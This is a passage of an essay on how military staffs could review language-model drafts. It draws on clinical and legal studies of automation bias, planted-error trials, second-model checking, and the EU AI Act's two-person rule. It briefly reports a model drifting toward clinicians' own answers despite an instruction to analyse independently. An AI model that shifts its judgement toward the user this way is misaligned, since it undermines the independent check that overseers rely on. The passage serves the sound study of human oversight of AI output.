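When editing hospital summaries, residents seem to have left more invented content in those written by a language model than in those written by physicians. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, senior physicians rated the edited versions equal in overall quality. They found the model-based ones more complete but rated them about one point worse for invented content on a ten-point scale. Residents had made over 20% fewer edits to the model's summaries. Most of the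 invented content was minor, such as events in the wrong order. The researchers did not test whether another editor would have removed it.

Trials with planted errors measure the effect of wrong advice more directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with physicians in Pakistan. The group whose advice included deliberate errors got the first-choice diagnosis right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the group given error-free advice. No physician had a colleague to check the answer.

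A later trial used language models as second checkers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on how three models from other families rated the advice. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the physicians saw both cues together, the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the traffic light.

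Other models can miss errors too. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested a method meant for checking AI-written code and analysis. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the material and the errors planted in it. The same model and models from other companies then looked for the errors. Even the combined reviews matched only 56.7% of the planted errors, though the automated comparison may have missed some correct finds. The experiment did not test a second human reviewer of code.

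AI errors can reach a court filing when several professionals each assume that someone else has checked. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 case in California, a lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline for a brief and sent it to colleagues at a second firm, who put the material into the brief without knowing that AI had produced it. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. Michael Wilner, the special master handling the dispute, found that about nine of the 27 legal citations were wrong and at least two of the cases did not exist. He discovered the problem because he found the argument interesting enough to look the cases up.

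The second firm in *Lacey* helped prepare the filing more than it reviewed it. Cases like this also can't show how often a second lawyer helps, because judges never see the invented citations that a colleague catches before filing.

None of these studies compared language-model drafts reviewed by one person with drafts reviewed by two, so any estimate of what a second reviewer adds is inferred from other tasks, such as monitoring a simulated plant or reading mammograms.

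### Language models in military staff work

Some military staffs already use language models for intelligence work. In *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* (2025), James O'Donnell of MIT Technology Review interviewed two intelligence officers from a US Marine unit that had sailed the Pacific the year before. One used language models to translate and summarize foreign news. The other used AI to help write daily and weekly intelligence reports for his commanders, and said that staff still had to validate the sources. That is a sensible rule for one reviewer, but O'Donnell does not describe any test of how well the officers followed it, or of whether a second officer found errors the first had missed.

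Traditional staff work gives each section some independence. In US Army planning, for example, the intelligence, operations and logistics sections each keep their own running estimate of the situation. A logistics officer who judges a plan by fuel and ammunition supplies has different information from the intelligence officer, so one may notice a problem the other cannot see. Much of this benefit would disappear if every section began with the same model-written summary. The sections would still sign off separately, and the commander might not realize how much of their agreement came from one source.

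How an organization uses a tool can matter as much as the tool. Kahn and colleagues say the US Army managed its Patriot missile system with a bias towards trusting the system, while the Navy managed its AEGIS combat system with a bias towards trusting people. They think each service built in its bias through training, doctrine and procedures, and that the Navy's approach also led to harm when people wrongly distrusted the automation. Their evidence is about weapons, not documents, but it suggests that telling officers to be sceptical of a model's draft could lead them to reject correct information as well as false claims.

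### Forming a judgement before reading the draft

Reviewers can protect their independence by writing down what they expect before they open the draft. In the brigade example, a reviewer could read the most important reports and note the two or three points any summary should contain. A draft that left out the bridging equipment would then conflict with those notes.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, who either could use an AI system from the start of each case or gave their own answers before seeing the AI's. The clinicians who started with the AI scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82% after revising, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who started with the AI did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

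People who answered first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the other group. That difference could also be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, when the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions. The extra time seems modest because both groups had to work through the case anyway. Reading the reports first would add much more time for an officer who would otherwise only skim a finished summary.

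The trial provides little evidence about protection against bad advice, because Everett and colleagues planted no errors and the AI alone scored at least as well as the clinicians using it. When advice is usually right, people who accept it early will tend to do well.

People may change an answer even after committing to it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw a model's answer with links to its sources. They rated whether each source supported the model's answer and could then change their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

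In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician switched away from the right answer. Physicians switched in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the wrong answer, compared with 2 of the 25 where they saw no such support. The numbers are small, and the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. Still, recording a first judgement doesn't seem to stop people from abandoning it. For a staff, the main benefit of the record may be that a supervisor can see that an officer changed a correct answer after reading the draft and ask why.

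The same precaution applies when a model is the second checker. Everett's team told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's answers, but clinicians pasted in the case and their answers together, and the AI's analysis then appeared to shift towards theirs. Staff who want an independent check from a model should leave the human's answer out of the input, since an instruction to ignore it may not work.

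### Working from the sources

A reviewer who opens the sources can catch errors that nobody could find in the draft alone. Links make this quicker, and in Chanda's study they gave some indication of whether the model was right. It was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians who rated each question thought a source supported the answer, and on 65.8% when most did not. But a source can seem to support a wrong answer, as it did for the physicians who switched, and links cannot lead a reviewer to a report that the model left out.

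To find omissions, reviewers have to start from the reports and check them against the draft. Suppose a reviewer does this for 15 of the 60 overnight reports, picked at random. The chance of picking at least one of the two that the draft omits is about 44%. A second reviewer who reads the same 15 does not raise that chance, but one who reads a different 15 raises it to about 75%. At three minutes a report, the check would take each reviewer 45 minutes.

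Dividing the reports this way means that only one person reads each report, and that person may not recognize its importance. The trade seems good when the main danger is that nobody opens the report. Staff could save more time if the model listed the reports it had used. If the list was accurate and contained 40 reports, one reviewer could read the other 20 in an hour and would be certain to see both missing reports.

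A second review can take up much of the time a model saves. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. In a study that *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes, a model cut the median time to complete a rehabilitation discharge summary from 23 minutes to 10, but 9 of 11 summaries in a safety sample contained at least one error that a therapist had to check. If a second therapist spent ten minutes on each summary, only three of the 13 minutes saved would remain.

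A staff could also have an officer write the summary and the model check it for mistakes. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* recommends this for clinical notes, arguing that people who only review drafts may grow tired, overlook errors and eventually lose the skill they need to question the model. The officer would also have read the reports before seeing any machine output. This arrangement gives up most of the time saved on drafting, so it probably makes sense only for the most important products.

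### Keeping reviewers' findings separate

Most offices review documents by passing one file around for comments, so the second reviewer sees what the first one wrote. Giving each reviewer a clean copy would be safer, because English radiologists copied each other's recall decisions and people check a reliable partner's work less carefully. However, someone would then have to merge the comments, and reviewers would spend time on problems that a colleague had already found.

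Separate copies also make it possible to record what each reviewer found. This matters because people with a partner checked as much as people working alone when they expected individual feedback. A list of the claims a reviewer checked, the reports they opened and the changes they asked for gives a supervisor much more information than a signature alone. Writing it might take a few minutes per product. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites similar advice for doctors, who should record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and have a better reason than that the system produced it.

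Planted errors show whether reviewers are independent, as in the earlier example of two reviewers who found 21 of the same errors. The errors in *Counting the Bandages* would be easy to adapt for this. A headquarters could insert last week's casualty figure or another unit's fuel state, and could create an omission by deleting an important report from the model's input. Someone outside the review might need several hours to prepare a useful test, but the staff wouldn't need to repeat it for every product.

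### Sending disagreements to another person

Staff can save time by calling in a second person only when the first disagrees with the model. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied one such arrangement, in which a person and an AI system judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

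The researchers reconstructed this arrangement from ten existing datasets, which contained over 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. The arrangement was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice and made the final decision themselves. It used the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, so it took considerably less human work than having two people judge every case.

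When the AI was wrong, however, the arrangement was correct about 12 percentage points less often than people with AI advice, seemingly for two reasons. If the first person independently makes the same mistake as the AI, the case never reaches the second. When a case did reach the second person, they rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, whereas people with AI advice who had started with the right answer kept it 80% of the time. The second person had not copied the AI, so people probably find these cases difficult too.

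The arrangement did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and the arrangement gained about 10 points in those cases. With the same gains and losses per case, it would do better on average as long as the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. But a headquarters that cares most about catching a rare and dangerous model error has reason to be wary, because the arrangement did worst when the AI was wrong. The headquarters could instead have two people judge the most important questions every time and use the cheaper arrangement for the rest.

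Berger and colleagues found that the arrangement worked better than AI advice when the second person had average or high skill, but worse when that person was among the least accurate. Since the second person sees a minority of cases, a headquarters could give the job to a busy senior officer.

A summary doesn't come with yes-or-no questions, so a staff would have to write some. For example, the officer and the model could each use the reports to judge whether the brigade is preparing to attack, withdraw or stay where it is. This would work for a few central judgements in each product, but it would miss any important subject that nobody had thought to ask about.

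### A law that requires two people

The European Union's AI Act requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people from a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. Under Article 14(5), an organization may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum cases where it would be disproportionate.

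The EU has postponed the rule, which was due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include remote biometric identification.

The word "separately" suggests that lawmakers wanted each person to reach their own judgement. But the article does not say whether the second person may know the first one's conclusion, as the FBI's verifier did in the Mayfield case. To avoid that weakness, an organization would have to go further than the text and hide the first conclusion from the second person. Even then, a close lookalike from the search could mislead both people.

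The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and Article 14(5) would not cover a written estimate even if it did. A headquarters that wants two separate reviews of a model's draft therefore has to write its own rule requiring them.
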